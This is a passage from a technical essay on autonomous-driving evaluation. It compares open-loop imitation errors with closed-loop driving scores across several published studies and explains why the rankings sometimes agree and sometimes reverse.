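Suppose that 70% of recorded drivers pass the box on the left and 30% on the right, and that a new policy passes on the left 20% of the time and on the right 80%. Each left pass gets a weight of 0.2 / 0.7, or 0.29, and each right pass gets 0.8 / 0.3, or 2.67. If 99% of the recorded left passes and 95% of the right passes ended safely, the estimate is

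$$0.7 \times \frac{0.2}{0.7} \times 0.99 + 0.3 \times \frac{0.8}{0.3} \times 0.95 = 0.958$$

The new policy should pass safely 95.8% of the time. Its score is lower because passing on the right was slightly more dangerous, not because the policy disagrees with the majority. An average error does not make this distinction.

However, the calculation needs the expert's action probabilities, and a log contains only the action taken. If a driver went left, the log doesn't record that they had a 30% chance of going right. Researchers have to estimate these probabilities from what people did in similar situations. The imitators that Cornelisse and colleagues trained provide such estimates, but even the one with 30 hours of data matched the recorded action exactly only 53% of the time. If an estimate of β is 10% too low at every step, the error compounds because the formula multiplies the estimates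 across steps.

The method also needs overlap: the expert must sometimes do what the new policy does. If no recorded driver passed on the right, there is no outcome to reweight for that maneuver. A planner that always returns one exact path has almost no overlap with any log, because no human drives exactly along that path. Expert logs also contain hardly any crashes, and reweighting cannot account for collisions that are missing from the data.

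The problem grows with the length of the drive because the weight is the product of the ratios at every step. If the new policy is 1.1 times as likely as the expert to take each recorded action, the weight after 40 steps, or four seconds at ten decisions per second, is 1.1⁴⁰, or about 45. A drive of the same length with a ratio of 0.9 at each step has a weight of about 0.015, so the first drive counts about 3,000 times as much as the second.

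Ratios above and below 1 can cancel out, so the loss of information depends on how widely they vary. If the steps are independent and the ratio at each step has variance v, the average squared weight is (1 + v)ᵀ, and n weighted drives carry about as much information as n / (1 + v)ᵀ ordinary ones. If the ratio is equally likely to be 0.9 or 1.1, v is 0.01, and 10,000 drives of 40 steps are equivalent to about 6,700 ordinary ones. If it is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, v is 0.25, and the same drives are equivalent to about 1.3.

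Importance weighting can therefore work for a policy that behaves almost like the expert, but it becomes unreliable for policies that differ more from the expert, which most need a fair alternative to average error. Cornelisse and colleagues found that, without a penalty for diverging, their self-play policies' action probabilities moved further from an imitator's throughout training. More refined estimators reduce the variance, but they cannot provide outcomes for actions that nobody took, so researchers use simulators for those.

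### Human-likeness as a goal of its own

The best reason to compare a car with human drivers is that they share the road. Cornelisse and colleagues point out that drivers pursue their own destinations but depend on shared conventions. Cars that all keep to the left in a simulation can drive safely there, but any one of them would be dangerous in a country where people keep to the right. The law settles which side to use, but it provides less guidance on how large a gap to accept or when to let someone merge, and other drivers still need to predict what a car will do in those situations.

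Self-play can hide a failure to learn human conventions because each car meets only copies of itself. Cornelisse and colleagues therefore added a small amount of human driving. They trained an imitator τ, which they call the anchor, on 30 minutes of it, and then penalised the self-play policy for differing from the anchor. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities:

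$$D_{\text{KL}}(\tau \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_{a} \tau(a \mid o)\,\log\frac{\tau(a \mid o)}{\pi(a \mid o)}$$

The sum is over all possible actions a, given the car's observation o. It is zero when the policy chooses each action as often as the anchor does. A policy that passed the box on the left and right as often as people do would therefore have no penalty, even though its squared error against individual drivers would be larger than that of a policy that drove into the box.

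They compared the results with those of SMART, a traffic model trained by imitation on Waymo's full training set, about 52 days of driving. The realism score in the table comes from Waymo's Sim Agents challenge and measures how well simulated behaviour matches recorded behaviour in features such as speed and distance to other vehicles.

| | Self-play alone | Self-play with 30 minutes of human driving | SMART |
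|---|---|---|---|
| At-fault collisions | 2.1% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Distance from the log (ADE) | 14.07 m | 5.93 m | not given |
| Realism score | 0.680 | 0.725 | 0.755 |

Adding human data to self-play made it both safer and closer to the log, so safety and realism need not conflict. But SMART, the most realistic of the three, had more than twice as many at-fault collisions as the anchored policy.

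Part of the safety gain may come from the test itself. The surrounding cars repeated their recorded movements, which fit the timing of the human who drove the ego vehicle. If a policy arrives earlier or later than that human did, the other cars do not adjust. Cornelisse and colleagues also tested policies on 200 especially interactive scenarios, with both replayed traffic and simple rule-based cars that react. For policies trained on 50,000 maps, the anchor lowered at-fault collisions from 4.9% to 2.6% in replayed traffic, but only from 3.8% to 2.8% in reactive traffic. For policies trained on 10,000 maps, the rate fell from 4.1% to 2.4% in replayed traffic, while the change in reactive traffic, from 3.2% to 3.5%, was within the margin of error. The rule-based cars do not follow every human convention either, so neither test shows how much human-likeness helps among real drivers.

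*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) likewise anchored self-play to a model of human driving. It measures distance from the logs by minADE, the displacement error of the closest of several simulated attempts. With the anchor, minADE fell from 12.7 to 4.1 metres, while realism rose from 0.710 to 0.741. The paper's version of SMART was much closer to the logs, at 1.8 metres, but had a lower realism score of 0.720, so closeness to particular drives is evidently different from resemblance to human driving in general.

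Predictability requires only the general resemblance, because other drivers just need a car to do something they could expect, and they could expect it to pass the box on either side. Chang and colleagues use the KL divergence in the opposite direction, with the policy's probabilities first, which fits this idea well. In the 70/30 example, a policy that always passes on the left has a divergence of log(1 / 0.7), or 0.36, and one that always passes on the right has a divergence of log(1 / 0.3), or 1.20. A policy that drives into the box, which no human does, has an infinite divergence. This measure therefore ranks the collision last, whereas squared error ranked it ahead of the safe pass on the right.

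It still measures human-likeness, not safety. An emergency swerve that few drivers would attempt scores badly even if it prevents a crash, and the result depends on the quality of the underlying model of human driving. The realism score also has flaws. In one of Chang and colleagues' examples, the recorded car turned into a parking lot while the simulated car continued straight along the road. The simulated car received a low score for its use of the map, although it had done nothing wrong.

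Distance from the log can still reveal something that a reward missed. Cornelisse and colleagues split the error of their unanchored policy into 13.3 metres along the road and 2.4 metres across it. The policy roughly followed the human's path but drove much too fast, finishing in 3.8 seconds on average, compared with 6.4 seconds for anchored policies. Training unintentionally rewarded speeding because it discounted future rewards by 1% per tenth of a second. Arriving after 3.8 seconds was therefore worth 0.68, and arriving after 6.4 seconds only 0.53.

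Researchers can therefore compare a policy with a recorded human driver whether they trained it by imitation or reinforcement learning, but in neither case should they treat the score as a measure of driving ability. *RAD* (2025), for example, describes a policy refined by reinforcement learning in three-dimensional reconstructions of real traffic scenes. It reports collisions as a measure of safety and, separately, average deviation distance as a measure of consistency with human drivers. The deviation is the distance to the nearest point on the human's path, so timing does not affect it. The car in the earlier example that started one second late would score 0 instead of 10 metres.

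## What happens when the same models are scored both ways?

An average error can rank a dangerous driver above a safe one, but open-loop scores would still be a useful guide if that seldom happened in practice. Researchers can check by scoring a group of models open-loop, letting the same models drive, and comparing the results. The results range from close agreement to opposite rankings, depending largely on how the models differ from one another.

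Most of these studies report the Pearson correlation coefficient:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the open-loop error of model i, $y_i$ is its driving score, and the bars mark averages. The correlation r is −1 if the driving score falls in a straight line as the error grows, and 0 if there is no such trend. Researchers often report r without the minus sign. The square of r is the share of the variation in driving scores that a straight line accounts for, which is 64% for a correlation of 0.8 and 16% for 0.4.

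### Choosing among steering networks

Codevilla and colleagues published one of the first large comparisons in 2018. Their 45 models were small by current standards and predicted only the steering angle. The models were trained on 12 minutes to 80 hours of driving, used one or three cameras, and varied in network depth and training method. The researchers tested each model at up to 11 stages of training, so their plots contain several hundred points.

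Besides MSE and MAE, they tried two error measures that tolerate small differences. One sorts steering angles into left, straight and right, and counts the frames in which the model's angle and the expert's fall into different groups. The other counts the frames in which the model's angle differs from the expert's by more than a set fraction of the expert's angle. If the fraction is 10%, steering 1.2 degrees where the expert steered 1 degree counts as an error, but steering 21 degrees where the expert steered 20 does not.

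The main results come from the town the models had not seen in training. For each error measure, the researchers discarded the half of the models with the worst open-loop scores. They then correlated the remaining models' error with their success rate, the share of trials in which the car reached its destination.

| Open-loop error | Test recordings | Correlation with success rate |
|---|---|---|
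| MSE | Front camera | 0.39 |
| MSE | Front camera, with disturbances to the steering | 0.54 |
| MSE | Front and side cameras | 0.77 |
| MAE | Front camera | 0.61 |
| Left, straight or right | Front camera | 0.65 |
| Relative tolerance | Front camera | 0.64 |

With ordinary front-camera recordings, mean squared error accounted for only 15% of the variation in driving success, while mean absolute error accounted for 37%. Weighting the errors by the car's speed or adding them up over several frames did not improve the result further.

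Changing the recordings helped more than changing the formula. The side cameras pointed 30 degrees to the left and right, so their images resemble the view from a car that has turned off course. The disturbances pushed the expert's car off its line, and the recordings show how it recovered. Both kinds of recording test whether a model can correct a mistake, which an undisturbed drive rarely requires.

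Keeping only the better half of the models affects all these figures, because it narrows the range of errors, and a narrower range usually weakens a correlation. The better half also depends on the measure, so the rows do not all describe the same models. Still, developers face a similar task of comparing the better models, because they can reject very poor ones without a careful test.

Closed-loop measures do not agree perfectly with each other either. The success rate correlated at 0.8 with the distance covered towards the goal and at 0.77 with the kilometres driven between infractions, but those two measures correlated at only 0.44. MSE on all three cameras correlated with the success rate about as strongly as the kilometres driven between infractions did.

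The researchers compared two models with similar average errors to see what the average misses. The first was trained on the front camera with mean squared error, and the second on three cameras with absolute error. In the town where they had trained, the first model drove straight for a while but crashed in every trial, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. The second completed most of its trials. Their steering curves looked much alike, except that the first model made a large error during a turn.

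A brief steering error barely changes a model's mean absolute error (MAE). At 10 frames per second, a five-minute recording has 3,000 frames. If a model's steering is off by 20 degrees for one second, or 10 frames, its MAE rises by 20 × 10 / 3,000, which is less than 0.07 degrees, but in that second the car can miss a turn and hit a wall.

Codevilla and colleagues also tested whether a developer could choose between designs by comparing their errors. For six design decisions, such as how much training data to use, they checked in each of the two towns whether the option with the lowest error also drove best. It did in 6 of the 12 cases with MSE, and in 10 with the relative-tolerance error.

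### Longer routes and control of speed

Aich and colleagues set a harder task, using 36 CARLA routes averaging 1.5 kilometres and models that controlled speed as well as steering. They built 82 versions of TransFuser, an imitation model that combines camera and lidar data. The versions differed in their image-processing networks, sensors and training time. Some also ran with 10% to 30% of their units randomly switched off, which widened the range of ability among the models.

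The errors that had done best in 2018 now did worse. The left, straight or right error had a correlation of 0.22 with the Driving Score, and the relative-tolerance error had a correlation of 0.56. Final displacement error correlated more strongly than both, and the best of the older measures reached 0.61.

Routes, models and closed-loop score had all changed since 2018, so the study cannot isolate the cause of the decline. Aich and colleagues suspect that the earlier test was too simple. The first of the two errors may also have been less useful because they set its threshold at the midpoint of the steering range, which probably puts all but the sharpest turns in the "straight" group.

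Their own proposal gives more weight to frames in which the model is unsure. They run the model several times on the same frame, randomly switching off different units each time, a technique called dropout. If the outputs vary widely, the frame is probably difficult for the model. The uncertainty-weighted error is

$$\text{UWE} = \sum_{k} \beta_k \, \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} u_i^{\gamma}\, \ell_k(\pi(s_i), a_i)$$

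where $u_i$ is the variance of the outputs on frame i, γ sets how strongly uncertainty counts, and the weights $\beta_k$ combine several basic errors $\ell_k$, such as MAE and MSE. Suppose a model misses by 2 degrees on an empty road and by 2 degrees at a busy crossing, where its outputs vary four times as much. If γ is 1, the second miss counts four times as much as the first.

This error correlated with the Driving Score at 0.69. When the researchers measured uncertainty by comparing several separately trained networks instead of using dropout, the correlation rose to 0.80. When they gave all 82 models the same frame weights, taken from a single model, it was 0.67 or 0.73, depending on how long that model had trained. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from emphasising difficult frames, whichever model identifies them. The comparison somewhat favours the new measure, because the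 researchers optimised its weights, while the older errors had nothing comparable to adjust.

### From simulation to real vehicles

Aich and colleagues repeated the comparison with two small vehicles. The first drove indoors on a level floor under constant light, while toy robots and dinosaurs crossed its path. In these tests, the uncertainty-weighted MAE of steering and speed control had the highest correlation with every closed-loop measure. The second was a large radio-controlled car that drove on an uneven pedestrian plaza, on a route with five turns and three pedestrians. The weighted error again best predicted the success rate, but the plain MAE better predicted the Driving Score. The researchers left tests on full-size vehicles for future work.

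*LiDAR-as-Camera for End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Aidla and colleagues, 2022) had already provided some evidence from a full-size car. It used the Lexus and the Estonian rally roads on which Balesni and colleagues later tested averaging. Tampuu and his co-author Matiisen had also worked on the 2020 survey that objected to open-loop scoring. The networks steered from camera or lidar images along a 4.3-kilometre section of road in both directions, at 80% of a human driver's speed. The closed-loop score was the distance driven per intervention by the safety driver. The open-loop score was the MAE of the steering angle on human drives along the same road in the same season.

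Over 17 test runs, the correlation was −0.76, stronger than the 0.61 for MAE in the 2018 simulation. A second open-loop measure, which did not use the human's steering, had a correlation of −0.72. It measured how abruptly the model's steering changed from one frame to the next. Tampuu and colleagues suggest that a model reacts inconsistently to similar images when it is unsure what to do. But a model that always steered the same way would be perfectly smooth, so smoothness alone is not a sufficient test.

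The strong result for MAE is due in large part to faulty runs. In four of the 17 runs, a software mistake swapped the red and blue channels of the camera image. In another four, the lidar was in a different place on the car than during training. These faults made the models worse at both predicting and driving, which strengthened the correlation.

Over the nine runs without these faults, the published values give a correlation of −0.71. In one of the nine, the lidar model had trained on the test road, and its open-loop error was measured on recordings from its own training data. Without that run, the correlation is −0.42. Eight runs are too few for a reliable estimate, especially because driving results vary by chance. One lidar model needed two interventions on one day and none on the next, with the same open-loop error both times.

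The test also left little room for alternative decisions, because the networks had learned to follow a road and the researchers did not count interventions at intersections or those caused by other traffic. The results are therefore evidence about how well MAE predicts lane-keeping, rather than whether it scores different choices fairly.

### When the rankings reverse

The result was the opposite for planners for city traffic, where those closest to the human path tended to drive worst. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared seven planners on 1,118 scenarios from nuPlan. Each planner received exact information about the map and the surrounding traffic, so errors in recognising objects did not affect the results.

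All scores run from 0 to 100. The open-loop score depends on how far an eight-second plan departs from the human's position and heading, and a scenario scores zero if the departure exceeds a threshold. The closed-loop score combines progress, distance from danger, speed limits and comfort, with heavy penalties for leaving the road and for collisions the planner caused. Dauner and colleagues ran the closed-loop test once with reactive traffic and once with replayed traffic.

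Four of the planners matter most here:

- The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) is a set of rules from 2000. It follows the centre of a lane and adjusts its speed to the car in front.
- PDM-Open is a small neural network trained on human drives. It receives the centre line of the route and the car's own recent motion.
- PDM-Closed extends IDM. It generates 15 candidate paths from five target speeds and three positions in the lane, simulates each for four seconds, and follows the one with the best score for safety, progress and comfort.
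- PDM-Hybrid follows PDM-Closed for the first two seconds of each plan. After that, a neural network shifts the waypoints towards where a human would probably be.

| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop, reactive traffic | Closed-loop, replayed traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Hybrid | 84 | 92 | 93 |
| PDM-Closed | 42 | 92 | 93 |
| IDM | 38 | 77 | 76 |
| PlanCNN | 64 | 72 | 73 |
| GC-PGP | 83 | 55 | 59 |
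| PDM-Open | 86 | 54 | 50 |
| Urban Driver | 82 | 50 | 53 |

PDM-Open had the best open-loop score of the seven, but in both kinds of traffic it drove far worse than IDM, which had the lowest open-loop score. Of the three learned planners from earlier research (PlanCNN, GC-PGP and Urban Driver), the two with high open-loop scores also drove poorly. PDM-Closed had an advantage in the driving test because it chooses its path with a formula that closely resembles the closed-loop score. IDM has no such formula but still drove better than every purely learned planner.

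One scenario in the paper illustrates two reasons for the reversal. IDM chose a different lane from the human driver and stayed safely on the road. It got a low open-loop score because its path was far from the human's, the problem that Tampuu and colleagues described in 2020. PDM-Open planned a path along the human's lane and scored well, but once it controlled the car, small errors accumulated until it left the road.

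The two scores can also move in opposite directions when researchers change a single setting. IDM calculates its acceleration as

$$\text{acceleration} = a - a\,(v/v_0)^{\delta} - a\,(s^*/s)^2$$

where v is the car's speed, $v_0$ is its target speed, s is the gap to the car in front, $s^*$ is the gap it tries to keep, and δ controls how gradually it approaches the target speed. On an empty road, a car starting from rest accelerates at the maximum rate a. Dauner and colleagues reduced a from 1.0 to 0.1 metres per second squared. The open-loop score rose from 38 to 48, while the closed-loop score in reactive traffic fell from 77 to 54.

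### Raising the score without changing the driving

PDM-Hybrid provides stronger evidence than a correlation because it isolates one part of the plan. nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds of a plan to steer and brake, and the planner soon replaces that plan, so the car never acts on later waypoints. The open-loop score covers all eight seconds. Dauner and colleagues doubled that score from 42 to 84 by changing only the waypoints beyond two seconds, while the car drove exactly as before.

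They also varied the point at which the neural network takes over. The closed-loop scores in this table are for reactive traffic.

| Waypoints that the network changes | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 87 | 58 |
| Beyond 2 seconds | 84 | 92 |
| Beyond 2.5 seconds | 84 | 92 |
| Beyond 3 seconds | 72 | 92 |

Letting the network change the first two seconds as well raised the open-loop score by only three points and lowered the closed-loop score by 34. So the first two seconds, which determined how the car drove, had little effect on the open-loop score. The later part of a long plan dominates distance measures because small differences in speed or direction grow with time. A plan that is 1 metre per second slower than the human is 2 metres behind after two seconds and 8 metres behind after eight.

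The 2023 nuPlan challenge ranked teams by the average of the open-loop score and the two closed-loop scores. An early version of PDM-Hybrid won among 25 teams with an average of 90, ahead of the runner-up's 87. PDM-Closed drives identically to PDM-Hybrid, but it would average about 76 with its scores from the first table.

Open-loop comparisons can still be useful. Dauner and colleagues suggest limiting the distance measure to a short horizon, such as two seconds, when the goal is to assess how human-like the driving is. They advise against using open-loop scores as the main measure of planning ability.

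A similar mismatch appears in software that forecasts the movements of other road users. Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Loop*, combined several forecasting models with planners and let the complete systems drive in simulation. More accurate forecasts did not always produce better driving. In some cases, a forecasting model with up to 86% fewer parameters led to driving that was as good or better. Driving quality also depended on whether the forecasts stayed consistent from one moment to the next and suited the planner.

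### Seven published models

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* compares open-loop and closed-loop scores for only seven more recent end-to-end models, using Bench2Drive results that Li and colleagues had collected. The open-loop measure is L2 error, and the closed-loop measure is a version of the Driving Score that also penalises driving too slowly.

The paper uses Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the models and ignores the size of the gaps between them:

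$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $d_i$ is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. In the table, rank 1 is the lowest value in each column, so a useful error measure would give a ρ close to −1.

| Model | L2 error | Driving Score | Rank by error | Rank by score | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.73 m | 37.72 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Hydra-MDP | 0.82 m | 52.80 | 2 | 6 | 16 |
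| VAD | 0.91 m | 39.42 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 0.92 m | 65.89 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| ThinkTwice | 0.95 m | 39.88 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| DriveAdapter | 1.01 m | 42.91 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| TCP | 1.70 m | 23.63 | 7 | 1 | 36 |

The squared differences add up to 64, so ρ is 1 − (6 × 64) / (7 × 48), or about −0.14. The paper prints −0.36, which does not match its own table. Its conclusion that there is no significant correlation holds with either figure.

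That conclusion is tentative because the comparison includes only seven models. With so few, ρ would have to be beyond about ±0.79 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the comparison could miss a moderate relationship. Adding or removing one model can also change the result. Without TCP, ρ is +0.37, which would mean that larger errors went with better driving. Adding TCP-Traj, a variant of TCP that Li and colleagues also list, to the original seven gives a ρ of −0.42.

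Chance affects the driving scores too. The same model's score varies by around 5 points between runs, according to the paper. UniAD, VAD and ThinkTwice are all within 2.2 points of each other, so their order could easily change in another test.

Individual pairs are more informative than the overall correlation. VAD and Hydra-NeXt differ by one centimetre in L2 error but by 26 points in Driving Score, far more than the usual variation between runs. TCP and TCP-Traj both have an L2 error of 1.70 metres, but TCP-Traj has a Driving Score of 36.78 and succeeds on 27% of routes, compared with 23.63 and 8% for TCP. TCP combines a planned path with directly predicted steering, accelerator and brake values, whereas TCP-Traj drives from the path alone. L2 error compares only paths, which would explain why the two models get the same error.

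The paper finds a much closer match with driving for NAVSIM's PDM Score, which grades safety and progress instead of similarity to a human.

### One design at different sizes

Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo found in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) that open-loop and closed-loop results can improve together. They trained 84 models of one design, with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, on 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. The amount of computing used for training varied more than 100-fold.

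The models predicted the movements of eight road users at once, choosing each small movement from a fixed set of options. Their main open-loop measure was cross-entropy loss, which depends on the probability p that a model gave to the movement that actually occurred:

$$\text{Loss} = -\log p$$

The total loss is the average over all predicted movements. This loss and an average distance can rank models differently when more than one behaviour is correct. Suppose half of all drivers pass a box on the left and half on the right. A model that gives each side a probability of 50% has a loss of −log 0.5, or 0.69, whichever side the driver takes. A model that gives 98% to driving into the box and 1% to each side has a loss of −log 0.01, or 4.6. Cross-entropy is therefore lower for the safe model, whereas MSE is lower for the path into the box.

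As training computation increased, the loss fell along a smooth curve. The distance between the recorded path and the closest of 12 representative predictions did too. A model can score well on this distance while also predicting other possible manoeuvres, as long as one of its predictions is close to what happened.

For the closed-loop test, the researchers gave the models a route and trained them briefly to plan for the ego vehicle alone. Each simulation lasted 30 seconds, with some road users repeating their logged movements and others reacting. Ten times per second, the model generated 128 possible paths. The software chose one that lay close to the others and made reasonable progress, and the car followed it for a tenth of a second. Choosing one of the generated paths avoids averaging left and right paths into one that the model never generated.

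The number of failed scenarios also fell as training computation increased, following the same form of curve as loss. Baniodeh and colleagues conclude that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance.

Part of that agreement may come from how the researchers defined failure. A policy failed a scenario if it caused a collision or made significantly more or less progress than the human driver. A car that waited safely for longer than the human could therefore fail. The researchers also adjusted every model to a similar level of assertiveness before comparing them, which removed one difference in driving style. The published curve combines all three kinds of failure, so it does not show how much collisions alone declined.

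Other evidence supports the general trend without relying on that definition. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that imitation and reinforcement learning models collided and left the road less often when trained on more scenes. The imitation model's improvement levelled off at around 20,000 scenes. The four imitation models that Cornelisse and colleagues trained also agreed with humans more often and drove more safely with more training data.

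### Why both results can be true

Baniodeh and colleagues argue that earlier studies compared models with different designs, sizes and training objectives, any of which could affect the two scores differently. Their own study changed mainly the scale of the models and their training. A simple model of the scores shows why this matters. Let q be a driving model's general competence, such as how well it understands traffic. Let s stand for everything that affects only its distance from the expert, and t for everything that affects only its driving:

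$$\text{Open-loop error} = -q + s \qquad\qquad \text{Driving score} = q + t$$

A lane preference or the far end of a plan belongs to s. The quality of the steering controller or the ability to recover from mistakes belongs to t. If q, s and t vary independently, the correlation between the two scores is

$$r = -\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\sqrt{(\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(s))(\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(t))}}$$

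Suppose researchers test increasingly large versions of one design, so that competence, q, has a variance of 9 while s and t each have a variance of 1. The correlation is then −0.9. If they instead compare several designs of similar competence, with a variance of 1 for q and 3 for both s and t, the correlation is −0.25. The open-loop test is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the group of models being compared.

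This formula alone cannot explain opposite rankings, because it does not allow r to be positive. On nuPlan, however, the traits were not independent. The rule-based planners did little to match human paths but were good at staying on the road, while the learned planners were better at matching human paths and worse at staying on the road. PDM-Hybrid did both well, so the two scores do not have to conflict.

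The 2018 study by Codevilla and colleagues contains both patterns. Its table compares models that differed only in the amount of training data, and then models that differed only in the methods used to keep them from memorising it, such as dropout and random changes to the training images.

| Model | MSE, training town | Success | MSE, new town | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes of data | 0.0086 | 44% | 0.0481 | 0% |
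| 1 hour | 0.0025 | 44% | 0.0217 | 4% |
| 5 hours | 0.0005 | 60% | 0.0093 | 8% |
| 25 hours | 0.0007 | 76% | 0.0166 | 4% |
| No dropout | 0.0014 | 92% | 0.0092 | 8% |
| Mild dropout | 0.0010 | 84% | 0.0074 | 20% |
| Heavy dropout | 0.0007 | 76% | 0.0166 | 4% |
| Heavy dropout and altered images | 0.0013 | 88% | 0.0051 | 36% |

More data generally brought lower error and more successful trials, although in the training town the 5-hour model had a lower error than the 25-hour model and still drove worse. Among the four models in the lower half of the table, the lower a model's error in the training town, the lower its success rate there, whereas in the new town lower error went with higher success.

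The reversal in the training town may be due to chance, since each success rate comes from 25 trials and the best and worst of the four models differ by only four successes. In the new town, the errors differ by a factor of three and the success rates range from 4% to 36%, so the order is less likely to be due to chance.

A large fall in open-loop loss is therefore a good sign when a developer enlarges one design or gives it much more data. The inference is much riskier when the gain is only a few centimetres, or when the planners come from different teams. Baniodeh and colleagues did not compare other designs, so their result doesn't show how large a difference in open-loop scores between designs must be to reliably indicate better driving.

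## Can a model match the human closely without watching the road?

The GIGAFLOW policy drove safely despite being far from the recorded human. An open-loop test can also fail the opposite way and give a good score to a model that cannot drive. The clearest examples are planners that receive no camera images.

### A planner with no cameras

*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) introduces AD-MLP, a small network whose only input is 21 numbers. Twelve give the car's position and heading in the last four frames, six give its current velocity and acceleration, and three encode a command to turn left, go straight or turn right. The network uses these numbers to plan the car's path for the next three seconds. It receives no camera, lidar or map data, so it cannot detect a bend, a red light or a pedestrian.

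On nuScenes, AD-MLP's plans were on average 0.29 metres from the human's path, compared with 0.37 metres for VAD, which uses camera images to locate lanes and traffic. With past positions as its only input, AD-MLP had an error of 0.97 metres. Adding acceleration reduced the error to 0.49 metres, then adding velocity reduced it to 0.35 and adding the command reduced it to 0.29.

The command reveals part of the answer because it comes from the recording. If the human's car moved more than 2 metres to the left during the next three seconds, the command was "turn left". But VAD also received the command, and AD-MLP had a slightly lower error than VAD even without the command.

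Papers on nuScenes usually also report how often a planned path overlaps another road user. The rate was 0.19% for AD-MLP and 0.14% for VAD, a difference of two or three samples out of 4,819. Obstacles in the test were placed on a grid of half-metre squares, which was so coarse that about 2% of the human driver's own paths counted as collisions.

Zhai and colleagues call their network an "impractical toy" that could not work on a real road. They built it to examine the scores.

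### How much did the cameras contribute?

*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) removed the past positions from AD-MLP's input because a human driver had produced them. The resulting network, Ego-MLP, takes only the car's current motion and the command as input. The paper compared it with two camera-based planners, VAD and UniAD, and with a rule that continues straight at the current speed. The last column shows how often a plan crossed the edge of the road.

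| Planner | Cameras | Car's own motion | L2 error | Crosses road edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ego-MLP | No | Yes | 0.35 m | 2.93% |
| VAD | Yes | Yes | 0.37 m | 2.47% |
| UniAD | Yes | Yes | 0.46 m | 1.59% |
| Straight on | No | Yes | 0.83 m | 8.62% |
| UniAD | Yes | No | 1.03 m | 1.93% |
| VAD | Yes | No | 1.25 m | 3.82% |

Without the motion data, both camera-based planners had larger errors than the rule of carrying straight on. Some published comparisons did not show this effect because the official versions of UniAD and VAD used motion data when processing the images, even in configurations that did not pass it to the planning module. With motion data used only in image processing, UniAD's error was 0.66 metres and VAD's was 0.72 metres.

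Li and colleagues then gave VAD blank images. Its scores for detecting objects and mapping the road fell to zero, but its L2 error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. Blank images raised the error of the version without motion data from 1.25 to 4.33 metres. Camera images can therefore help VAD plan, but it made little use of them when it also had the car's speed.

Changing the speed input had a much larger effect than blanking the images. When the researchers halved the speed input and left the images alone, the error rose to 3.19 metres. A slower car covers less ground, so its plan should be shorter, and this result alone does not show a fault. The small effect of blank images is better evidence that VAD's plans depended little on the road.

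### Leaving the road

The road-edge measure reveals differences between planners that L2 error does not. Ego-MLP has the lowest L2 error in the table, but its plans cross the road edge almost twice as often as those of UniAD with motion data.

A developer who looks only at L2 error may also reject training that lowers the road-edge rate. Li and colleagues built a simple camera-based planner without motion data, then trained a version to recognise map features as well. With the map training, L2 error rose from 0.55 to 0.96 metres, but the road-edge rate fell from 4.26% to 2.60% and the collision rate on turns fell from 2.25% to 0.78%. Turns make up only 13% of the evaluation samples, so they have little influence on the average.

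Counting road-edge crossings is not a sufficient test either. When Li and colleagues set VAD's speed input to zero, it planned to stay almost still and crossed the road edge in only 1.23% of cases, fewer than any planner in the table. Some of the mapped edges are also safe to drive over.

Improving one safety measure can make another worse. UniAD has an optional final step that moves its plans away from other road users. In the official version, this step lowered the collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised the road-edge rate from 1.72% to 7.83%.

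### The human has already reacted

A car's recent motion predicts the next few seconds well because the human driver has already responded to the road. Suppose a driver approaching a red light at 10 metres per second has just begun to brake at 2 metres per second squared. With speed v and acceleration a, the distance covered after t seconds is

$$x(t) = vt + \tfrac{1}{2}at^2$$

After 1, 2 and 3 seconds, the car is 9, 16 and 21 metres down the road. A planner without cameras can calculate these positions exactly from the speed and acceleration, so its error is zero, although it has no information about the light.

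Suppose a camera-based planner detects the light and brakes equally hard, but has to estimate its speed from the images and gets 11 metres per second. Its planned positions are 10, 18 and 24 metres ahead, and its average error is 2 metres. Speed errors like this help explain why planners without motion data do so badly on L2 error.

The planner without cameras makes its error just before the human reacts. One second before the braking starts, it plans to be at 10, 20 and 30 metres, while the human will be at 10, 19 and 26, an average error of about 1.7 metres. Once the human brakes, the recording supplies the new acceleration and the error disappears. If the planner controls the car, however, nobody brakes, so the car continues at 10 metres per second with zero acceleration and drives through the red light.

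*Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) found the same shortcut in a more recent planner. The researchers replaced the planner's camera images with stored information from earlier drives at the same place, which includes the road layout but not the current traffic. The planner still stopped at some red lights. In most of the cases they examined, the recorded motion showed that the car was already braking, and the stored layout helped the planner continue the manoeuvre.

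They then tested this planner on 14 real scenes in the RealEngine simulator, scoring it on safety and progress. In open loop it scored 87.1, slightly above the 86.6 of the version with cameras. In closed loop it scored 72.3, compared with 88.2 for the version with cameras. After the first step of a closed-loop test, the planner receives the motion its own decisions produced instead of the human's.

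### Copying the last action

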